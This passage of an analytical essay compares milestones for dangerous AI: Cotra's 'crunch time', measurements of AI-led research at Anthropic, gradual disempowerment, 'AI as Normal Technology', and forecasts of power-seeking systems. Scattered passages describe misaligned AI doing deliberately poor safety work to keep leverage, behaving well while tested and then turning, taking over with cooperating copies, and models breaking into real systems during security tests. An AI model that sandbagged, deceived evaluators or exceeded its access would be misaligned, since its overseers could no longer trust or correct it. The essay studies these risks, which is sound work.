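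The period ends when AI becomes too powerful to control. Cotra's default estimate is that this would happen about 12 months after the period starts. Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarises the window as perhaps a year or less. Cotra thinks 12 months is far too short, and if a clear warning came, she would want the world to take 10 or 20 years over the same transition.

Because AI might not be very dangerous at the start, Cotra wants society to redirect as much AI labour as it can from improving AI to protecting people from the AIs that come next. The first job is alignment, so that each generation of AI helps people control and align its successor. AIs that are good at finding software vulnerabilities could find and fix them in power grids and weapons systems before attackers use them. Others could help people detect new diseases and make vaccines and protective equipment faster. She also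 hopes AI could help people reason together, negotiate and find policies that many of them like, which might help with problems such as dividing up the resources of space.

People have often used a technology to solve problems it created. Cotra mentions cars, which made drive-by shootings possible but also gave the police a way to chase the gunmen. With AI, people would have much less time to adjust.

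The plan does not rule out a pause. Cotra sees pausing as a matter of degree, with the share of AI labour spent on developing more powerful AI falling from nearly 100% towards zero. People would use the time for protective work. Cotra would rather move forward slowly for ten years than stop for ten years and then make a sudden jump. She would also accept some further progress if it made AI much better at, say, defending against disease without making it uncontrollable.

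In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed that companies adopt common limits, and cross each one only when they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own figures, but warned that limits based on loss have drawbacks, including that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Limits like these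 might lengthen crunch time, if companies kept to them.

### Why the plan might fail

Cotra thinks the most likely cause of failure is that companies won't redirect much of their AI labour to safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to play a growing part in that work, but she says they have made no numerical commitments. When rivals are close behind, a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very clever people might use the equivalent of only 100 on safety.

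According to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Both shares are far higher than the one in a thousand that Cotra fears, but far short of the large redirection she wants.

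The AI might also refuse to help. Wiblin suggested that asking a misaligned AI to solve alignment was the worst use of the plan, and that giving it other problems would be safer. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do bad work on defences against disease, and one that wanted to escape suspicion would have a reason not to help people think more clearly. She is fairly optimistic that researchers could still get useful work out of early systems by restricting and checking them. But constant checking slows the work, and too little could let the AIs take over.

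The plan would also fail if the window were too short. Cotra thinks it needs at least six months to a year in which people notice what is happening and can act on it. If AI went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. Because large organisations are slow to change direction, she would also like companies to gradually increase the share of AI labour going to safety, well before they need it.

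Funders outside the companies would have further difficulties. At the time of the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for salaries. Cotra thought it might later make sense to spend most of it on AI labour, but the leading company might keep its best models to itself, or the price of computing power might rise sharply. She suggested that a foundation could prepare by owning chips, which it could rent out until it needed them, or by holding shares in Nvidia, which would probably rise with the price of computing power. Some defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, also take too long to leave until crunch time because they require factories and warehouses as well as ideas.

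### Has crunch time begun?

The podcast Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast the interview as *It's Crunch Time* (2026), and its host says in the introduction that crunch time is "arguably here now". He points out that, by March 2026, predictions Cotra had made in January had already begun to come true. He also mentions reports that Anthropic's new Mythos model had found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This is good evidence that AI was improving faster than a leading forecaster had expected, but it doesn't show how much AI was speeding up AI research, which is what defines crunch time.

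Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a more direct measure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. (Reuters gives the starting point as 1% in March.) Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Software screened each action before an agent carried it out. In more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total.

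This rise is very fast, and it suggests that AI has taken on work that people were directing only months earlier. But Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. The estimate also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers only one company.

The 26% is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If a project used to take 100 days, and Claude now did 26 days' worth of it instantly while everything else took as long as before, the project would take 74 days, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

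Output per researcher is a little closer to what matters. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, but if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

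Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of AI progress, because experiments also need computing power, which faster researchers do not create. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. The post takes this to mean about 40 times and considers it much too high. The same productivity figure can therefore support very different conclusions about whether crunch time is near.

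To estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

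Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

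By Cotra's description, crunch time had not begun by the autumn of 2026. She describes AI doing all or almost all of the research, with ten years of progress happening in one or two, at least five times the normal pace. According to Anthropic, AI leads about a quarter of the work, and METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before. The podcast host's looser description, AI that can "dramatically accelerate" AI research, leaves more room for argument, because some people would call a doubling dramatic. Neither Cotra nor the host gives a number that would settle it. Still, the share of work led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is a good reason to prepare now, although the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

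### The two periods on one timeline

If events followed Cotra's default, with a year between automated AI research and uncontrollable AI, the two periods would overlap like this:

| Event | Crunch time | Acute risk period |
|---|---|---|
| AI does almost all the research at a leading company | Starts | Already under way on the broad reading, not yet open on the strict one |
| Someone could build AI that disempowers humanity | Nearly over | Under way on both readings |
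| AI is beyond human control | Over | Still open unless that AI, or something else, stops anyone from building another |
| Something reliably prevents anyone from building such AI | Over, or postponed for as long as the protection lasts | Over |

One company could get through crunch time successfully while the acute risk period continues. Suppose a careful company uses its AIs to solve alignment for its own models, but a careless rival six months behind ignores the method. The rival could still build something catastrophic unless the careful company can share its methods, persuade the rival or put strong enough defences in place. This is why MIRI asks what would end the acute risk period. Cotra's plan is a way to use the available time, and it does not specify what the lasting protection would be.

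The acute risk period could also end before crunch time started. If governments agreed on a lasting and reliable halt while people still did most AI research, nobody would have to rush through a 12-month window. MIRI now aims for such a halt, whereas in 2017 it expected AGI to arrive before the acute risk period ended.

### Starting crunch time without being dangerous

An AI could start crunch time while being unable to disempower anyone, because it only needs to be very good at AI research. Cotra imagines "savants" whose only skill might be helping the next generation of AI to learn from fewer examples. Even if such a system made a company's research ten times as fast, it might be unable to hack a bank, win an argument or recognise what a government is. It would lack the strategic awareness in Carlsmith's definition and would be far from being takeover-capable AI.

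Wiblin remarked that such a system would not be very troubling in itself, but Cotra is concerned about what it might build. She compares it to AlphaFold, which is very good at predicting protein shapes but has no broader understanding of the world. Through something like a blind search, such systems might find a training method that produced a general and very powerful AI almost at once. Throughout the preceding months, people would know that crunch time had begun, but they would have no AI that could help with biodefence or diplomacy.

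Cotra thinks that in most cases people could direct the savants to make AI better at the skills it lacked. That would use up part of the window, and a company under pressure from its rivals might prefer to make its AI better at research.

There is some evidence that AI can speed up research without posing an immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Their skills were not limited to research, though. If the reports about Mythos are right, Anthropic's AI is already good at finding security flaws, which could help with the defensive work Cotra wants but could also make an uncontrolled AI much more dangerous.

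## The view that no capability threshold marks the danger

The milestones so far all give people something to watch for, such as a kind of AI system, a thing AI could do, or a date after which action is useless. Some writers doubt that any level of AI ability will mark the start of the danger. One group fears that people will gradually lose their influence over society, while another expects AI to spread slowly enough for people to keep it under control. Both think the outcome depends mainly on how much authority people hand over to AI, which could be a lot even if the AI is mediocre.

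### Why economies and governments need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without people's work, so they tend to fail if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second protection because they have never seen a society without it.

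Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money because she is paid for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at about 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines left people something harder to do. A calculator does the arithmetic while a person decides what to calculate, but AI might do both.

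Companies would be under pressure to let AI make their decisions, since a rival that did so could act faster. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave companies with fewer people to hire. In the milder outcome, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a state income, but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

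Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has pushed governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. They compare a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to today's oil states, which can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. The comparison supports only part of the argument, since oil states still need people to run their police and armies. A government with automated forces would not have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians who passed them and carried them out.

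Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas in a culture compete to spread. In the past, a harmful ideology could do only so much damage, because a community that it ruined could no longer pass it on. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later even other companies' models would adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

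People might notice all this and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues expect many remedies to move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would starve, but people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. A country could instead require that people, not AI, make the important decisions. If other countries did not, the strongest economies might be the ones where people had the least influence.

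This account requires neither a sudden improvement in AI nor an AI that plans to seize power. Each AI could follow its instructions perfectly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many AI systems involved and no single defining event. Without such an event, it is hard to write resolution criteria for a forecast.

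Kulveit and colleagues still allow for some kinds of threshold. They call the loss of influence effectively irreversible and want researchers to look for tipping points beyond which it becomes critical. These would be facts about society rather than about an AI model, but people can try to date them. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who in 2024 gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He thought four-fifths of that chance fell between 2030 and 2040.

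To detect the change, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Wages would be a poor guide, because both optimists and pessimists would expect them to rise in the early years. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, AI takes over tasks until none are left, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. A likely reason is that cheap machine work makes the tasks that still need people more valuable, until so few remain that workers have to compete for them.

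### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe, with every change making the next one worse and no serious opposition. He argues that people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could cause strikes, new political movements or conflict between states before the AI exists. Jedlička calls an abrupt change of this kind a social singularity. He claims that a steady decline is not the only possible future, but not that a social singularity would make people safer.

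This criticism is fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They mostly explain why it would fail and say little about when it might succeed. It did succeed against nuclear power, which public fear of accidents held back in many countries despite its benefits. But people could see who was to blame for a reactor accident. It would be harder to identify which company took away voters' influence, or when they lost it, so opposition might form more slowly.

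### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more hopeful reason for rejecting thresholds. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology. They expect it to transform society over decades, and they think people can control it without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs.

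Proponents of this view argue that a better AI model changes little until companies turn it into products and organisations learn to use them. Electric generators did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, and factories gained much only when their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures illustrate the argument better than they describe current use. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted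 the disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence meant achieving one's goals in many areas, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin was powerful largely because other people obeyed him. The argument is not completely reassuring, because people could obey a mediocre AI too.

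Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Writers who fear superintelligence worry that capability will bring power, and that power will lead to loss of control. They doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep it from gaining that power. They would give each system access only to what it needs for its job, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install the equivalent of circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think that person would either stop checking carefully or lose out to a less careful competitor.

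Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative risk", one whose true probability may be zero, which research could establish. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, but it was already either on course to do so or not, and more measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar outcome for misalignment because organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. For example, a robot that robbed a shop when told to fetch paperclips quickly would never be allowed to run a factory.

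*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), a follow-up essay from AI as Normal Technology, applies this view to dates. Its subtitle says that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts", and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody would need to act if a company announced that it had built AGI.

### What its authors have said since

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They plan to turn their system for testing AI agents into an early warning system that would detect when agents cross capability thresholds for transforming particular fields. They call these thresholds necessary for a large effect, but not always sufficient. Carlsmith was also looking for a necessary condition, so their disagreement with him is narrower than the subtitle suggests.

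Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research by August 2026 makes that look too confident. They would not consider this a serious problem for their view, because they think an AI cannot remove outside limits, such as laws and the time needed for experiments on people, by improving its own design. The publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual pattern.

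The speed of adoption is a bigger problem for them. In 2025 they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and that the adoption rate was a key measure to track. But by Anthropic's figures, Claude took on its share of the company's research within six months. An AI company can use its own models without waiting for customers to change their habits. Adoption could therefore be slow in hospitals but very fast in the industry that produces more powerful AI.

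In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them on danger rather than jobs in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). By their account, he agreed that growth, employment and wages so far looked as they would with a normal technology. But he thought that AI might quickly become dangerous in many areas, and that its unexpected abilities justified extraordinary government action.

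In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company. To deal with attackers, they rely on society's ability to defend itself. For years anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws at a scale no person could match, and defenders have benefited because they could run these programs on their own systems first. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes like this were painful, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now. But they doubt that restrictions on AI companies would help for long, since freely available models trail the best private ones by only a few months.

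That last claim gives a threshold some practical use. If the best private model gains a dangerous ability, defenders have perhaps a few months before many other people have it too. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay leaves out military AI because they thought it needed a deeper analysis. So it doesn't address some of the scenarios that most worry people who write about takeovers, in which AI or a small group gains control of armed robots.

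### Catastrophe without agents

Another objection to Carlsmith's requirement that a dangerous system plan and understand power is that people can already do both. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI that is very good at hacking and manipulation but has no plans of its own. The agency's staff decide whom to attack, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures, and the AI carries out each step. The critic who raises this objection compares the case to Stuxnet, the computer worm the United States developed to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The worm did sophisticated damage, but people had done all the planning.

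One objection is that the staff and the AI together form a system with all three of Carlsmith's properties. The writer answers that the difference still matters in practice, because police and access controls can stop people, and people who direct an AI leave messages and other traces. One person can also direct only a limited number of AIs. This limit weakens the argument somewhat, since a small group trying to keep control of the whole world would probably need AI to do much of the planning. Stuxnet damaged some machinery, which is very far from disempowering humanity. But the argument gives a reason to expect serious danger earlier than Carlsmith's definition suggests. It keeps advanced capability as a threshold and drops the other two conditions.

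An earlier analysis of agency separates AI that pursues bad goals from three other sources of danger: people who misuse AI, accidents in complicated systems, and pressures such as arms races. Its author thinks that AI agents are the clearest route to an existential catastrophe, and possibly the hardest to avoid. If powerful AI turned out not to be agentic by default, he would focus on the other three. This is a reasonable division of effort, but it assumes that people can tell whether there is an agent.

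It isn't always clear whether an institution is an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as companies, are agents because they have something like beliefs and goals and act on them. Carlsmith says that his arguments don't apply to a system in which people are significant parts. If both are right, a company that replaced its staff with AI one job at a time could eventually become the kind of planner he fears, without anyone deciding to build one. The gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe might then produce an agent, even though it didn't need one at the beginning.

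### Why others keep a threshold

People who keep a threshold think that a capable planner is different in kind from other hazards because it may resist correction. Narayanan and Kapoor's shopping robot fails its early tests because it is stupid. A robot that understood it was being tested could obey the law until it was in charge of something important, so its good record in small tasks would be weak evidence of how it would behave in large ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise tests.

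Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside a system, and that better AI will help them detect deceptive systems as well as build them. Their argument depends heavily on detection keeping up, which is an open question.

Kulveit and colleagues could instead answer that institutions resist correction too. A company that profits from a social media algorithm may fight a regulator who wants to change it, even though the algorithm itself doesn't resist its engineers. In Kokotajlo's example, narrow AIs spread through the economy until commercial interests similarly block any slowdown. Companies still differ from an AI that resists correction, because voters can defeat a company and its managers don't think faster than regulators do. But that difference might disappear if AI came to run both companies and regulators.

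People can also use a threshold to decide when to act. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid needing one by recommending measures that are worth taking whenever the danger comes, such as fixing software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. That works for cheap measures, but a halt to AI development would cost so much that few governments would agree to it without some sign that the time had come. Kulveit and colleagues face the same difficulty with their own remedies. They admit that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more reason companies have to get round it, and that restrictions need wide adoption to work. If people lose influence slowly, every country has an excuse to keep delaying.

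Finally, companies may remove limits on AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their best evidence is self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But car crashes are easy to see, and they concede that market forces didn't reward caution in social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. Companies that intend to keep limits in place may also fail to do so. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a misconfiguration had given models internet access during security tests, and that the models had broken into real systems.

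Slow adoption so far is weak evidence about what companies will do later. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. A company might take ten years to trust AI with its accounts, then trust it with everything else within a year.

### Disagreements of fact and of emphasis

Some of the dispute is only about where to look for danger. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny that an AI might seize power suddenly, and a society that no longer needed human workers would be easier to seize. Cotra wants to track how many people AI still depends on, because a fall in that number would be a sign that AI is becoming self-sufficient. Kulveit and colleagues care about nearly the same number, because they think dependence on people keeps institutions responsive. A government could collect this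 figure without first deciding who is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about mass surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power, but they think such harms are unlikely to become existential. Their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is factual, and largely about whether people can oversee AI that does most of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's work to be too fast, complex and large in scale for anyone to check closely.

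Narayanan could watch the same company as Kulveit and colleagues and reach the opposite conclusion about whether people controlled it. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan expects AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. He could say that the chief executive was still in control, because he set the goals and could overrule the AI. Kulveit and colleagues would ask how companies fared when their managers often overruled AI. If those companies did as well as their rivals, the control would be real. If they kept going out of business, managers would have the right to overrule AI but could not use it in practice.

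## Do dangerous systems arrive before or after AGI?

Forecasts of dangerous AI and forecasts of AGI often come from different people. Cotra expects much faster progress than the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so comparing her date for self-sufficient AI with their date for AGI would mostly reflect that disagreement. Forecasters who have given numbers for both kinds of milestone are better evidence, but there are only a few.

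### Carlsmith's 65% and his reviewers

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build APS systems affordably by 2070. The median answer among twelve reviewers was about 70%, but the philosopher David Wallace gave 10%, one anonymous reviewer gave 90%, and another seems to have meant more than 99%. Garfinkel, at 30%, was among those who expected AI to take longer. Some of the spread may come from the definition, since Lifland wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness and Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning.

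Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave similar odds that APS systems would arrive by 2070, at 77% and 75%, but they disagreed widely about the danger. Kokotajlo put the chance of an existential catastrophe by that year at 65%, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad gave only a 0.1% chance to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive. The probability that APS systems arrive by a given date is therefore an upper limit on the risk Carlsmith describes, and the real risk may be almost anywhere below it.

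### The superforecasters' 80% and 40%

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, put Carlsmith's questions to 21 of them in September 2022. Working alone, they estimated the chance of APS systems by 2070 at anywhere from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. They then challenged each other's answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and had a last chance to update in May 2023. The final median was 80%.

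The superforecasters also gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. So they thought APS systems by 2070 were more likely than AGI by 2100.

Suppose one person held both of the 2070 forecasts. The futures in which APS systems are feasible divide into those with AGI and those without it, so

P(APS and no AGI) = P(APS) − P(APS and AGI).

The probability of both APS systems and AGI cannot exceed the probability of AGI, which is 40%. The probability of APS systems without AGI is therefore at least 80% − 40% = 40%. It is at most 60%, the probability of no AGI. This forecaster must think that if APS systems are feasible by 2070, there is at least a 50% chance that AGI will not exist by then.

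Carlsmith noticed the gap and pointed out that the two forecasts are technically compatible because their definitions differ. He left open whether the definitions differ enough to justify a gap that size.

There are two reasons to doubt that the superforecasters quite meant this. One is that they forecast whether it would be possible and affordable to *build* APS systems, but whether AGI would *exist*. Some of the 40-point gap could therefore come from futures in which people could build AGI but have not done so. This probably explains only part of the gap, because the same group gave a 90% chance that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems once they could.

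The other reason is that 80% and 40% are medians of two separate sets of answers. For example, three forecasters could give APS systems 80%, 85% and 50%, and AGI 60%, 40% and 35%, in the same order. The medians would be 80% and 40%, but only the second forecaster would have a gap of 40 points or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least one of them must have had a gap that large, but most of them need not have.

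Their other answers suggest that they did see APS systems and AGI as different things. They gave a 1% chance that Carlsmith's whole argument would come true by 2070, or 1.25% if APS systems are feasible. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it would end humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. The later deadline explains some of the difference, but a group that thought the two milestones were the same would have had little reason to treat AGI as nearly five times as dangerous. These answers don't support a firm 40% chance of APS systems without AGI, but the group does seem to have given that outcome some smaller chance.

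The two sets of premises show where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree.

| Premise, each assuming the ones before it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
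| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the dangerous kind of system would arrive and be hard to make safe, but far less confident that it would do much harm. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, not 1%. The product of the medians need not equal the median overall estimate. Long chains of premises may also push people towards low totals, and Good Judgment raised this concern with them directly in its survey.

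Carlsmith said he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He also thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill is little help.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong competition records that Lifland helped start. In 2022, after the team had spent several weekly meetings on Carlsmith's report, eleven members answered questions about AI. They gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". Under that condition, a nuclear war before anyone could build APS systems would not count against the forecast. The team did not give a probability for APS systems themselves, so its answers don't show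 whether it expected them before AGI.

The team forecast two milestones of general progress, giving transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, and AGI a 73% chance by 2100 without that condition. A 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe would account for the difference, so the team may have regarded the two milestones as roughly the same event. That would make sense, because the AGI question defined AGI by the size of the transformation it could bring about.

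The answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The combined figure was 14% among the five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, the source of much of the concern about AI risk, before they joined the team. Lifland also recalled that when the team discussed Carlsmith's report, almost everyone gave at least 5% to disempowerment by 2070. Good Judgment's superforecasters, who had considered the same argument, gave 1% to much the same outcome.

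### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

By 2026, the forecasters who thought most about dangerous AI were predicting dates a few years away, and small differences in definition had begun to matter more. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that for someone with timelines this short, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives. She proposes three thresholds that apply to any field of work.

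A field reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce something in it without any people. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and harvesters have raised yields enormously, but they would stand idle without farm workers. A field reaches *parity* when losing its AI would harm it more than losing all its people. People may still be better at many parts of the job. A field reaches *supremacy* when it would do better without people. Chess is already there, because a human partner adds delay and expense to a strong chess program without improving its play.

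Cotra applies the thresholds to two fields, AI research and AI production, that she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories and their machines to power stations. In the spring of 2026, she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might already have reached it. She thought parity would take perhaps another couple of years and would give the field the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expected supremacy within a year after that.

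The AIs produced by this process could probably learn new skills, including controlling robots, mining, and making chips, from far less data than today's systems need. As companies built enough machines for the AIs to operate, production would then pass through the same three stages. Cotra writes that at production supremacy, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

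Cotra's median for AI research parity was early 2030, and her median for AI production parity was mid-2032. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt compares these dates with his own. His medians were early 2031 for AI research parity and late 2034 for parity in the whole AI supply chain plus everything relevant to winning wars. The two-year difference on the later milestone is partly because he includes war, which Cotra leaves out, and partly because he expected slower progress from the start.

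Greenblatt's later milestone is close to a sufficient condition for AI being able to defeat humanity. At parity in industry and war, AIs without people would be worth more in both than people with only the AI of 2020, so if all the AIs turned against people together, they would be the stronger side. Like Karnofsky's scenario of 300 million copies, this argument assumes that the AIs would cooperate and leaves open whether they would want to fight.

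Greenblatt also estimated when AI would beat the top human experts at virtually any work that can be done remotely, which is among the strongest definitions of AGI. His median for this kind of AI was around three and a half years after his median for research parity, which puts it in about the second half of 2034. He gave research parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He warned that his estimates were unstable and had moved towards later dates in the week before he published them.

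### Why the gap between two medians is too long

Greenblatt's median estimate of the time between AI research parity and AGI was about 1.75 years, half the three and a half years between his median dates for the two milestones. He warns against treating the difference between those dates as the time the world will probably have to prepare for AGI after parity.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone have a long tail of late dates, because a milestone that hasn't been reached can't come earlier than now but could take decades. Around the start of 2026, Lifland's median for the automation of coding was 2032. He gave a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

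Long tails can put the medians of two milestones further apart than the median delay between them. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 9 years, and the second is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 6 years later. The median wait for the first is 4 years, and the median delay after it is 2. The second milestone then has nine equally likely arrival times: 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 10, 11 and 15 years. Their median is 8 years, which is 4 years after the median for the first milestone, because a long wait at either stage is enough to make the second milestone late.

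Greenblatt's estimate of 1.75 years also differs partly because it assumes that research parity arrives before 2035, and he thinks that early arrival and fast progress afterwards go together. If parity came in mid-2028, he would expect an even shorter gap.

The same caution applies to Cotra. Her two medians are about two and a half years apart, but if her forecasts have similar tails, she should expect the typical gap to be shorter.

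### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project has forecast dates for a sequence of milestones, from AI that automates coding to AI that is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls the last milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI and uses it as its definition of AGI. Its forecasts have moved a long way, both earlier and later.

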